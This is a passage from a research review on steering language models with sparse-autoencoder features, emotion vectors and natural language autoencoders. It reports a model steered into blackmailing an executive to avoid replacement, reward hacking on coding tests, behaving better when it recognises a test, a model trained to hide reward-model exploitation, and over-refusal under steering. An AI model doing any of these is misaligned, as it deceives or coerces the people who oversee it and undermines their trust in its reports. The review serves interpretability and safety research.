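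The two questions differ only in the name, so their form can't explain why the model answers one and declines the other. The steering result also shows that the features influence the decision. But they track familiarity with the name rather than knowledge of the answer. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. His name was apparently familiar enough to switch off the model's default refusal, even though the model did not know the answer.

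### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, found emotion directions with a variant of the difference-of-means method rather than a dictionary. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions, on 100 topics, and averaged the activations for each emotion from the 50th token of each story onward. They subtracted the average across all emotions from each emotion's average, then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral text.

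They call the effects of these vectors "functional emotions", meaning patterns of behaviour modelled on how people act when they have an emotion. The term does not imply that the model feels anything. The vectors respond in the same way to the emotions of fictional characters and users, so they are not specific to the assistant.

#### Preferences

To measure preferences, the researchers had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, which included formatting data and helping someone commit fraud. They converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They then steered only on the words describing half of the activities.

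The "blissful" vector raised the scores of the steered activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model would otherwise choose half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time after the first change and 15% after the second. All 35 vectors had the same strength, so disturbance alone can't explain why some raised the scores and others lowered them. The more strongly a vector's activation had correlated with the model's preferences before steering, the more the vector changed them (r = 0.85 across the 35 vectors).

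#### Blackmail and cheating

The most important results concern harmful behavior. In one test, the model plays an AI that reads a company's email and learns that another system will soon replace it and that the executive in charge is having an affair. In another, the model has to write a function that sums a list faster than ordinary Python code can. It can pass the tests only by exploiting a pattern in the test data, a form of cheating called reward hacking. The table gives results at a strength of 0.05.

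| Steering | Blackmails the executive | Cheats on the list function |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| More "desperate" | 72% | 100% |
| Less "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| More "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Less "calm" | 66% | 100% |

The pattern also held on average across seven impossible programming tasks. The rate of cheating rose from about 5% at the lowest setting of the "desperate" vector (−0.1) to about 70% at the highest (+0.1).

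Turning up either the "happy" or the "sad" vector reduced blackmail, so the increase does not come from steering in general or from negative emotion in general. Vectors unrelated to emotion would test this more broadly. The blackmail rate alone can also be misleading, because a lower rate does not necessarily mean better behaviour. With the "angry" vector, the rate peaked at a strength of 0.025 and then fell, partly because the model told the whole company about the affair instead of using it for blackmail.

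Steering also had side effects on ordinary conversation. Turning up the "happy", "loving" or "calm" vectors made the model more likely to agree with users inappropriately, while turning them down made it harsher. When one user claimed that their paintings predicted disasters, the unsteered model politely suggested coincidence, but with "loving" turned up it called the ability a gift. Turning up "calm" to prevent cheating would therefore risk making the model agree with users when it shouldn't.

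#### Concept or vocabulary?

*World Properties without World Models* (2026) questions whether the vectors represent emotions or just the vocabulary that goes with them. The story instructions forbade naming the emotion or using synonyms, but a story about desperation still contains words that often appear near "desperate". In one of Anthropic's examples, a man has lost his job and his wife and faces arrest. The paper repeated the procedure with static word vectors, which give each word the same vector in every context. Simple averages of these vectors could also identify the emotion, even on new topics.

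This is a good objection to the claim that recognising emotions in stories demonstrates an abstract concept, but it is weaker against a test in which the wording hardly changes. Sofroniew and colleagues varied the dose in a message about taking Tylenol for back pain, and the emotion vectors responded to whether the dose was dangerous. An average of word vectors would have difficulty capturing that danger, because it depends on the drug and the number together.

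The cheating experiment is also hard to explain by vocabulary alone. With the "desperate" vector turned up, the model cheated on the list function without any visible sign of emotion in its text. If the vector only made desperate words more likely, those words should have appeared. Someone reading the transcript would also have had no warning.

### Suppressing test awareness

The blackmail results come from an earlier snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The finished model recognised the scenario as a test so often that it never blackmailed anyone. The absence of blackmail is hard to interpret, because the model might behave differently in a scenario it did not recognise as a test.

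Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, released with the model in 2025, describes using steering to study the model's awareness of being tested. According to the news site Transformer's article *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, representations of "fake or suspicious content" and of "rationalism and AI safety" grew stronger during training and were also active on the emails in the blackmail test. When the researchers suppressed such features, the model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more.

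The model may have behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, but steering can also damage a model in ways that make it less careful. Suppressing random features at the same strength can show how much of the increase comes from such damage, but not whether the suppressed features carry other relevant information. A feature for AI safety, for example, may carry information about both tests and why blackmail is wrong. Suppressing it could then lead to worse behaviour even if the model's estimate of whether it was in a test stayed the same.

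In its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models did. Its internal representations also appear to largely distinguish tests from real use, though the effects on its behaviour have so far been modest.

### Reading activations as text

Counting how often a model mentions a test misses any unstated suspicion that it is being tested. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) introduces a way to look for such suspicion without searching a dictionary of features. Its natural language autoencoder (NLA) works like an SAE, but compresses each activation vector into a few paragraphs of text instead of a few feature strengths.

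Both halves of an NLA start as copies of the model under study. The *verbalizer* $V$ receives one activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description $z$. The *reconstructor* $R$ sees only the description and tries to recover the vector. Training reduces the average squared error:

$$L = \big\langle\,|\mathbf{h}-R(z)|^2\,\big\rangle, \qquad z \sim V(\mathbf{h})$$

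The symbol ∼ means that the verbalizer samples its description, so the same vector can get different descriptions. The reconstructor is trained with ordinary regression and the verbalizer with reinforcement learning, which gives a higher reward when the description leads to a more accurate reconstruction.

This objective doesn't require the text to make sense to a person, so the researchers first trained both halves on Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of ordinary text. After this step, the NLAs explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and further training raised this to 60–80%. To check whether the two halves were using a hidden code, the researchers reworded the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made reconstruction only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

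#### What the descriptions revealed in Claude Opus 4.6

In tests before Claude Opus 4.6 was released, an early version sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one case it answered in Russian, and the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the message contained any plausible clue. The descriptions suggested that the model took the user to be a Russian speaker writing in English. This finding led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.

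In another case, the model had to use a calculator that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of 491. It reported 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and relied on its own result. A separate analysis of how features influenced the output supported this. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers doubt that it had planned to deceive.

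Researchers can also use the descriptions for steering. They edit a description, have the reconstructor turn the old and new versions into vectors, and steer with the difference. In one experiment, a user asked for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of a single token and steered at that token. The model then gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector, which controls for general disturbance. Because the edit contained no instruction to choose an odd number, the steering can't have worked simply by making the inserted word more likely.

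#### Unspoken test awareness

To measure unspoken suspicion, the researchers described the activations at 50 random tokens in each of Opus 4.6's responses and flagged a response if any description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 real programming sessions, both of which were about designing tests. In 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of responses, and in seven of those the model never mentioned a test. The method can miss many suspicious responses. In the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which the model openly expressed suspicion, apparently because the 50 tokens seldom included the relevant passage.

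The researchers then checked whether changing the model's suspicion would also change the measurement. They made steering vectors by subtracting activations on an ordinary prompt from activations on a matching prompt that told the model it was being tested. In all six evaluations they tried, adding these vectors raised the measured awareness and subtracting them lowered it.

The increase is weak evidence, because the NLA may just have been detecting the vector the researchers had added. The decrease is more informative, since it suggests that something similar was present before they intervened. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, without any steering. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in every case, although several differences could be due to chance.

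#### False details and hidden knowledge

NLA descriptions contain many false claims about the text the model has read. For a passage about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the passage did not mention. Claims about general themes were true more often than claims about specific details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable. These checks apply only to claims about the text, and there is no direct way to check a claim about what the model suspects.

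The researchers also tested whether NLAs could help uncover a hidden objective. Anthropic had trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to exploit known flaws in reward models, which score answers during training, and to hide that it was doing so. Another Claude model then investigated this version with different sets of tools. With an NLA, the investigating model could find the cause of the behaviour even without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without that access.

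However, the verbalizer began as a copy of the model being investigated, so it had learned from the same training documents about flawed reward models. The phrase "reward model biases" in a description might come from the verbalizer's own training rather than from the activation. The source may not matter much to an investigator looking for any sign of a hidden objective, but it matters more for the claim that the description reflects what the model was representing at that moment.

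## When a feature's name does not predict its effect

Steering with a feature often doesn't have the effect its label suggests. Most of the persona features with suitable labels failed to make open-weight models misaligned, and none of the features with deception labels stopped the lie in the Snails and Slugs game.

An SAE can produce this mismatch because the encoder vector that detects a feature is separate from the decoder vector used for steering, and training doesn't take into account what the model goes on to write. The effect of steering depends on which later parts of the model respond to the decoder vector. So a feature can reliably indicate that a text mentions green and still have no influence on whether the model answers "green".

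### Two features for "green"

Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, found a feature of this kind when they asked a language model for the colour of grass. They used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can write to several later layers. Two of the active features looked almost identical. Both were in the middle layers, were active on the same token, responded to computer code that mentions green, and directly promoted words for green. Suppressing one of them changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", but suppressing the other left the answer the same.

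The two features differ in what they connect to later in the model. The one that changed the answer feeds into features for colour names in several languages, including one that makes the model output the word "green". The other, which seemed to do nothing, feeds into features for hexadecimal codes, which web pages use to specify colours. Suppressing it therefore changes the answer to a question about those codes, though not to the question its label suggests. When asked for the hex value of green, the model normally answered 00FF00, but with this feature suppressed it answered 0000FF, the code for blue.

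The researchers ranked a feature's connections with a measure called TWERA. It starts from the virtual weight between two features, which is how strongly the earlier one's output raises or lowers the later one's activation. Virtual weights alone can mislead, because two features may have a strong connection but almost never be active on the same text. TWERA therefore also accounts for how much the two are active together. Suppose a feature for green has a virtual weight of 0.9 to a feature for golf and 0.4 to a feature for colour names. If the green feature is active with the colour-name feature ten times as often as with the golf feature, the colour-name feature ranks higher.

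Goel and colleagues then tested whether these connections help to predict the effects of steering. They collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features. In each group, only one feature changed the model's answer to a given prompt when they suppressed it. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features from most to least likely to be that one, and the researchers converted the position of the correct feature into a normalised rank:

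$$\text{normalised rank} = \frac{\text{position} - 1}{\text{number of features} - 1}$$

A score of 0 means that the correct feature always came first. Random ordering would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it most | 0.457 |
| Those texts and the words it directly promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its top downstream features | 0.381 |
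| All three | 0.355 |

The downstream features helped more than the promoted words did, but even the best score is closer to random ordering than to a perfect ranking. In a group of five, that score would mean the correct feature ranks 2.4 on average, compared with 3 for guessing. The groups consisted of features that were hard to tell apart by their usual descriptions, so the first row doesn't show how well labels work for ordinary features. Goel and colleagues ask readers to treat the results as preliminary.

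#### "Desperation" in Claude Haiku 4.5

The same team tried the method on the blackmail scenario, in which the "desperate" emotion vector had made Claude Sonnet 4.5 more likely to blackmail an executive. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises the scenario as a test and refuses to take part. The researchers found several features related to desperation, which activated on similar texts and promoted similar words. Only one connected to features about experiencing desperation and acting on it, while the others connected to features about discussing it. Steering with that feature made the model commit blackmail, and steering with the others had no effect.

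An operator who picked one of the other features for monitoring might get an alarm whenever a user discussed a desperate character, and learn little about what the model was likely to do. But the evidence comes from one scenario, and the study doesn't report how often the steered model resorted to blackmail.

### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish input features, which mainly reflect the text the model has read, from output features, which mainly affect what it writes. They measure both with the logit lens, which passes a feature's decoder vector directly to the model's last step, where activations become logits. This gives the 20 tokens that the feature most promotes.

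The input score is the share of a feature's most strongly activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, the researchers give the model a neutral prompt ("In my experience,"), amplify the feature strongly, and look at the next-token probabilities:

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\Big)\,p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{unsteered}}$$

Here $p$ is the probability of the highest-ranked listed token, $r$ is its rank, and $|V|$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. If amplifying a feature raises the probability of one of its tokens from almost zero to 0.8, making it the top-ranked token, the score is about 0.8.

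A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 is active on the word "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strength, and at high strength the model repeated the word "school". The feature seems to represent that the model has just read "primary", so amplifying it makes the model continue as if it had. A feature in layer 22 has the opposite profile. It promotes the word "hair", though other tokens activate it most strongly, and at a suitable strength the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

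The same pattern appeared in random samples of features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the reverse was true. Few features scored high on both, and some of these also behaved like the "primary" feature. For example, one that promotes the word "contact" made the model write about lenses.

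Features in the middle layers scored low on both measures. Both measures rely on a short list of words, which suits concepts such as hair. Secrecy can affect a whole plan without making any particular word likely, so a feature for it could have a low output score and still be useful for steering. This is a serious limitation for abstract concepts, which researchers often look for in the middle layers, as they did in Claude 3 Sonnet.

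#### How much does filtering help?

Discarding features with low output scores improves steering on average. In one test, another model scored steered answers out of 2, based on whether they included the concept, read fluently and followed the instruction. In Gemma 2 9B, filtering raised the average score 1.9-fold at layer 20, from 0.293 to 0.546, and 1.2-fold at layer 31, from 0.387 to 0.470. Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement because they compare their filtered features with the lower scores that other researchers had published for unfiltered features, rather than with their own unfiltered features.

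A filter improves the average steering result by removing features that don't work. Even a low threshold discarded about 60% of the features. Someone who wants to steer a particular concept may find that the filter removed its only feature.

### Do more interpretable features steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a clear label is a good sign of a useful feature by checking whether dictionaries with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three open-weight models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They counted a dictionary as interpretable if a language model could use its feature descriptions to predict which texts would activate the features.

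The relationship between interpretability and steering performance was positive but weak, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.298. Ignoring ties, the more interpretable dictionary was also better for steering in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was stronger among the sparsest dictionaries (0.54), while those with hundreds of active features per token showed no clear relationship.

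The team then selected features by how much amplifying them changed the probability of the model's most likely next token. Among these features, the correlation fell to 0.08, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So once researchers select features this way, a dictionary's interpretability does little to predict how well it will steer. This result compares whole dictionaries, however, and a clearly labelled feature could still be a better choice than a vaguely labelled one from the same dictionary.

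The selection method itself improved steering. The table gives average scores, again out of 2.

| Model | No selection | Selected by output score | Selected by change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.133 | 0.233 | 0.328 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.171 | 0.292 | 0.399 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.142 | 0.255 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. That figure is the average difference between the two methods' percentage improvements over unselected features. Measured directly against the output score, the gains in the table are 41%, 37% and 13%. In Gemma 2 9B, the new method did worse than the output score for two of the five SAE designs. They also steered with several groups of features from each dictionary and kept the best group, so some of the gain comes from choosing after seeing the results. Even with this selection, the best average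 score is only a fifth of the maximum.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) finds that the features most strongly associated with a behaviour are not the best set for steering. Features that point in a similar direction to a probe for the behaviour tend to steer about equally well, so adding them to the set may help when a dictionary has split one concept into several features.

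### When other features compensate

A feature can detect something accurately and still have little effect on the model's output because the model represents the same information elsewhere. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied this in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the correct next word is "Mary". Some SAE features were active almost exclusively when a particular name was the answer. Ablating one of them reduced the model's preference for that name, but the model was still correct on 98% of prompts after fifteen were ablated at once. The fifteen features together explained only 31% of the variance in the activations, so plenty of information remained.

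The most selective features tended to have the weakest effects (r = −0.56). When Munigety reworded the prompts, the features stayed active on the right names, but their effects became much weaker. A test on new texts could therefore confirm a feature's label without revealing that its effect has weakened. The model was very small and the task simple, so the size of these effects may not carry over to larger models.

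Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that features can also have a joint effect that none has alone. They steered Qwen3 1.7B with three features labelled for philosophy of mind, disclaimers about being an AI, and wonder at the cosmos. Suppressing any one of them left a recipe for tomato soup intact. When they suppressed all three at the same setting, some recipes kept their layout but had meaningless codes instead of content.

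These codes appeared in 7 of 72 answers. The three features' labels have no apparent connection with soup. The codes appeared in 6 of 2,400 answers when the researchers used random directions that distorted the activations about as much, and in none of 360 answers when they suppressed five other sets of three features. Suppressing those other sets also damaged the answers, but in more ordinary ways, such as repeated words.

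### Labels that fit only one range of activation

In the same study, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen question the usual way of checking a label, which is to steer one feature at one typical strength. A steering grid instead tests a single feature, a set of features and a matched random direction, each at several strengths. They argue that a label may describe only what a feature does in its normal range.

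The clearest example is a feature in Gemma 2 2B labelled for disclaimers, such as "I don't have feelings". When the researchers turned it down, the share of answers to introspective questions that contained a disclaimer fell from 97.2% to 61.1%, as its label suggests. But the share of answers written as "we" also rose from 5.6% to 100%, which the label doesn't suggest. Most of these answers were as varied and fluent as unsteered text, so the change wasn't a symptom of the model breaking down.

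In Qwen3 1.7B, a similar feature seems to do the opposite of what its label suggests. Turning it up should produce more disclaimers, but the disclaimer rate fell from 87.5% to 34.4% at a moderate setting and to zero at a higher one. At the moderate setting, the model wrote like a philosopher contemplating the nature of thought, but only 12 of its 96 answers were free of heavy repetition, compared with 89 of 96 without steering. Much of this result therefore reflects a damaged model.

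Standard checks for incoherence, which detect very short answers and single words or characters repeated many times in a row, missed the damage and flagged none of the 96 answers. A measure of vocabulary variety revealed it. Other steering studies could miss the same problem, since a model that repeats whole phrases can pass as coherent. The researchers also screened the 50 features most associated with introspective answers in Qwen and found no other coherent change of voice, so there is little evidence yet that such changes are common.

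### Recognising a name without calibrating the answer

Features like the "known answer" ones in Claude 3.5 Haiku might be useful for making a model answer when it has the information and decline when it doesn't. Vicentino tested this in *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* (2026) on Qwen3.6-27B, a much larger model than most in this area of research.

Given one known and one unknown entity, the best feature for detecting familiarity ranked them correctly about 81% of the time. But steering with it did not improve the model's decisions about when to refuse. Ablating 200 features at once, about 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect 4 to 8 standard deviations larger than that of ablating random sets of 200.

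The intervention made the model confabulate, even though it passes a control that many steering studies lack and would count as a success by the usual standards. Vicentino had a Claude model check whether the answers were correct. For known entities, wrong answers had risen from 62% to 77%, and correct answers had fallen from 8% to zero. A random control can show that an effect is specific to the chosen features, but researchers still have to check that it is the effect they wanted.

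The unsteered model's 8% shows that, as in Claude 3.5 Haiku, recognising a name did not mean knowing the answer. A familiarity feature may therefore never have been a good candidate for calibrating answers.

### Side effects

Steering can also change behaviour unrelated to the feature's label. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made an early measurement of this in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked at the features active when Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refused to explain how to make a Molotov cocktail. They chose the one that most reliably increased refusals and clamped it to an activation of 10 or 12 (raw values, not multiples of its maximum). The table gives refusal rates on the WildGuard safety benchmark and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems.

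| Setting | Refuses unsafe prompts | Refuses safe prompts | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Clamped to 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Clamped to 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 35.6% |

The feature generalised well from one prompt about a firebomb to many kinds of harm. But at the higher setting, the model refused most safe prompts and lost more than half of its accuracy in maths. The model refused none of the test questions, so over-refusal doesn't explain the lower scores. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be entangled with general abilities. Steering strongly along an unrelated direction might also damage the model, so we can't conclude from the scores alone that refusal has a special connection with maths.

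#### Off-target effects in Claude 3 Sonnet

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) measured side effects for 29 features related to social bias and politics in Claude 3 Sonnet. For all 29, steering factors between −5 and 5 had relatively little effect on MMLU accuracy, which dropped sharply outside this range. But the effects of steering were not predictable even within this range. Raising the steering factor for a "gender bias awareness" feature from −5 to 5 increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%.

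Gender bias may have increased because the feature made the model pay more attention to gender without making it any fairer. The feature's label came from texts that discuss gender bias, so it doesn't indicate which way steering will push the model's judgements.

The political features had similar problems. A feature for anti-abortion views increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percentage points, while a feature about immigration increased them by only 3.9. People who hold one of these views often hold the other, so the "anti-abortion" feature may represent a broader political outlook. Anthropic also suggests the concepts may be correlated inside the model. The exact figures are uncertain because the researchers sampled only ten answers per question.

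More encouragingly, turning up a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" tended to lower bias in all nine categories of the test without reducing accuracy on it. The overall bias score fell by only about 3%, but age bias fell by 17%.

#### Automatic feature selection

Newer tools have not solved the problem. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer, which chooses several features and their strengths from a short description of a behaviour. They used it to steer two Llama models towards each of 14 styles, such as concise or humorous, while the models answered 171 MMLU questions. Average accuracy fell from 64.1% to 46.3% in the 8B model and from 85.5% to 73.4% in the 70B model.

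The loss of accuracy depended on the style. In the smaller model, steering for concise answers left accuracy at 60.8%, while steering for humour reduced it to 32.2%. The researchers counted an answer as wrong if it lacked the required tag, so part of the loss may come from broken formatting. But the coherence of the reasoning also fell, from 4.57 to 2.24 on a five-point scale in the 8B model.

### Can researchers predict side effects in advance?

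Testing every feature at every strength takes a lot of compute, so it would help to identify troublesome features before steering. In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict two properties. Stability is how consistently a feature changes the output in the same direction across contexts. Collateral spread is how many other features in a later layer change when the feature is steered. The predictors included how close a feature's direction is to others, how often it is active with other features, and how strongly it promotes particular tokens.

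Duan measured 300 features in each of four open-weight models and fitted a predictor for each. Duan then used the predictors to select a "clean" group of new features, with high predicted stability and low predicted spread, and a "messy" group with the opposite. The table shows the results of steering with both groups on new texts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Model | Stability, clean / messy | Spread per unit of effect, clean / messy |
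|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 / 0.538* | 3.49 / 4.01* |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 / 0.803* | 0.682 / 0.707 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 / 0.212 | 0.209 / 0.281* |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 / 0.214 | 0.433 / 0.450* |

The predictions worked on both measures only in GPT-2 small. In Llama, the clean features had about a quarter less spread but were no more stable, and in Gemma the improvement was tiny. The most useful predictor also differed between models, so researchers would have to refit the method for each one. With a dictionary four times as large for the same Llama model, the benefit was less reliable and appeared in stability instead of spread.

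These tests applied small pushes at a single token and measured changes in other features, not whether the model lost abilities. They don't show whether steering a feature with a clean prediction would have preserved Phi-3 Mini's maths ability.

In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) predicted how strongly a researcher has to steer a feature. For each feature, they found the lowest strength that raised the model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Features whose directions had many close neighbours tended to need weaker steering. The rank correlation reached −0.55 in one layer of Gemma 2 9B but was no stronger than −0.27 in Llama 3.1 8B. The pattern weakened or disappeared in the deepest layers they tested. In Qwen3-8B, the neighbours helped predict whether a feature would work at all, but not how much strength it needed.

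Their explanation is that pushing along one direction also pushes its neighbours, which can add to the effect. In GPT-2 small, Duan found that crowded features also disturbed more of the model's other features, so the features that are easiest to steer may be the least precise. Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, so their data can't show whether this holds for the features that needed the least force.

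## Sparse autoencoders compared with other ways of steering

An SAE is one of several sources of steering directions. A researcher can also subtract average activations, train a vector to have a particular effect, or take the output of a single neuron. If those directions steer just as well as an SAE feature, successful steering with the feature is only weak evidence that the dictionary has found something the model uses.

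### Vectors made from a few examples

Templeton and colleagues compared features with difference vectors in seven cases. They made each difference vector by subtracting activations on a few prompts without a concept from activations on a few prompts with it, then used the vector to steer Claude 3 Sonnet. The difference vector matched the feature in two cases and failed in five. The researchers cautioned that such vectors might do better with larger datasets.

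The caveat matters because the comparison was uneven. The SAE had learned from a huge amount of text before anyone chose a concept, while each difference vector came from a handful of prompts. A vector computed from so few prompts also captures other differences between them, such as length or tone. Averaging over many matched pairs of texts, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) does, should remove much of the effect of these other differences.

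A single contrasting pair of prompts can sometimes produce an effective steering vector. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested, its rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* reports that the best vector for this came from one such pair, and that SAEs did not beat it. So the failures in Claude 3 Sonnet don't reflect a general limit on vectors made from few examples, though one success doesn't show how often such vectors work.

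### AxBench and the reply to it

AxBench, a benchmark that Wu and colleagues introduced in 2025, compares steering methods on a larger scale. The model receives an ordinary instruction, such as "Write a poem", while the researcher tries to get a concept, such as baseball, into the answer. GPT-4o then gives the answer 0, 1 or 2 points each for following the instruction ($s_1$), including the concept naturally ($s_2$) and being fluent ($s_3$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

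$$S = \frac{3}{1/s_1 + 1/s_2 + 1/s_3}$$

The harmonic mean of scores of 2, 1 and 2 is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) = 1.5. If any score is 0, the overall score is 0, so a good poem that doesn't mention baseball scores the same as gibberish about baseball. Steering too weakly can therefore lower the score as much as steering too strongly, and a method's result depends heavily on how well the researcher chooses the strength.

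Wu and colleagues found that simple baselines outperformed SAEs. Prompting, or telling the model to include the concept, was much more effective than both steering with SAE features and LoRA, a method that fine-tunes a model by training a small number of added weights. In *Steering LLMs?*, a reply from May 2026, Jørgensen and Hansen object that prompting has an unfair advantage because developers train these models to follow instructions. That objection is reasonable if the aim is to learn about features, but it doesn't matter if the aim is only to produce a particular kind of text, such as a poem about baseball.

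Their main argument is that the benchmark gave SAEs poor labels and badly chosen strengths. They kept the task and the scoring but changed the following:

| | Wu and colleagues | Jørgensen and Hansen |
|---|---|---|
| Source of labels | Neuronpedia, a public website with automatically written labels | Tags that people had given to forum posts |
| Choice of features | Features with existing labels | The 50 best matches between a feature and a tag |
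| Steering strength | One value for all features | A separate value for each feature |

The tags came from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where a user might tag a post "baseball" or "mlb". For each post, Jørgensen and Hansen measured the share of tokens on which a feature was active. If the share exceeded a threshold, they counted the feature as predicting the tag. They compared these predictions with users' tags using an F1 score adjusted for how common each tag is, which avoids the problem that made Tahimic and Cheng's detector of wrong programs look accurate. They dropped tags with too few posts and features with very low output scores. For each feature, they tried steering strengths from 100 to 575, using some answers to choose the strength and others to score it.

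With these changes, steering with SAE features came close to LoRA's published score on AxBench but still did worse than prompting. The features often produced the topic in their label even when the researchers matched them to tags using only the texts that activate them, not the output score. This method of selection makes the result better evidence for the dictionary than the overall score. Both sparser and less sparse dictionaries worked, whereas Wang and colleagues had found the clearest link between interpretability and steering in the sparsest ones.

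The result doesn't show that a dictionary would do well on a concept chosen in advance. Jørgensen and Hansen chose concepts and features together and kept the best matches, so they never had to steer towards a topic the dictionary had no good feature for. Their topics also tend to have their own vocabulary, unlike secrecy or honesty. And their method needs labelled examples, which a researcher could use to make a difference vector without training an SAE.

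The ranking of methods may also depend on how researchers apply the steering. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) compared several steering settings on the same kinds of SAE. Scaling the steering strength to the size of the model's activations gave the best average score from an AI judge, but a fixed strength often produced more answers that changed a lot.

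### One vector, four tasks

A more basic problem is that a direction may not stand for one concept. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steers a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of the tasks is writing with negative sentiment. If the direction stood for one concept, increasing its strength should produce more of that concept rather than a different behaviour.

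In a second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steer a model well on their own task, but whose sum steers it toward an unrelated third task. This conflicts with the idea that the contributions of different concepts add up, so successful steering at one strength can't establish that a direction stands for a concept in general.

One objection is that these vectors may not resemble SAE features or difference-of-means vectors, because Hewitt trained them to produce strange behavior. Hewitt sees no reason to call the other kinds more natural, asks anyone who does to define the difference, and notes that trained vectors often steer better.

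The objection is stronger as a point about prediction. Hewitt's vector had four effects because training selected for them, whereas an SAE's training doesn't select for any effect on the output. So when steering with a feature produces what its label describes, the result supports the label, because the prediction could easily have failed. That support extends only to the steering strengths the researchers tried. Hewitt accepts that some directions may be linear, and argues only that researchers shouldn't rely on this without strong tests.

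### Are features parts of the model?

The dictionary size a researcher chooses partly determines which concepts get a single feature. In the Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries, the one San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary was replaced by two in the next and eleven in the largest. If the dictionaries listed the model's own components, a larger one should keep the features of a smaller one and add the missing ones. The model may well represent the city at several levels of detail, but in that case none of the three dictionaries has the "right" number of features for it.

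The features an SAE learns also depend on the random starting point of its training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025), Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B and found that only about 30% of the features matched between runs. They regard an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of what the model uses. A feature that appears in only one run may still steer well, since its direction can overlap with something the model uses, but its exact boundaries probably come from the SAE rather than the model.

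In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on untrained transformers with random weights. An automated test rated the resulting features about as interpretable as those from trained models. This is plausible because even an untrained network turns different words into different vectors, so an SAE can find features for particular words. A good interpretability score therefore doesn't show that a feature reflects anything the model learned. Steering is a better test of that, because no direction in an untrained network could make it write a coherent plan to keep a secret.

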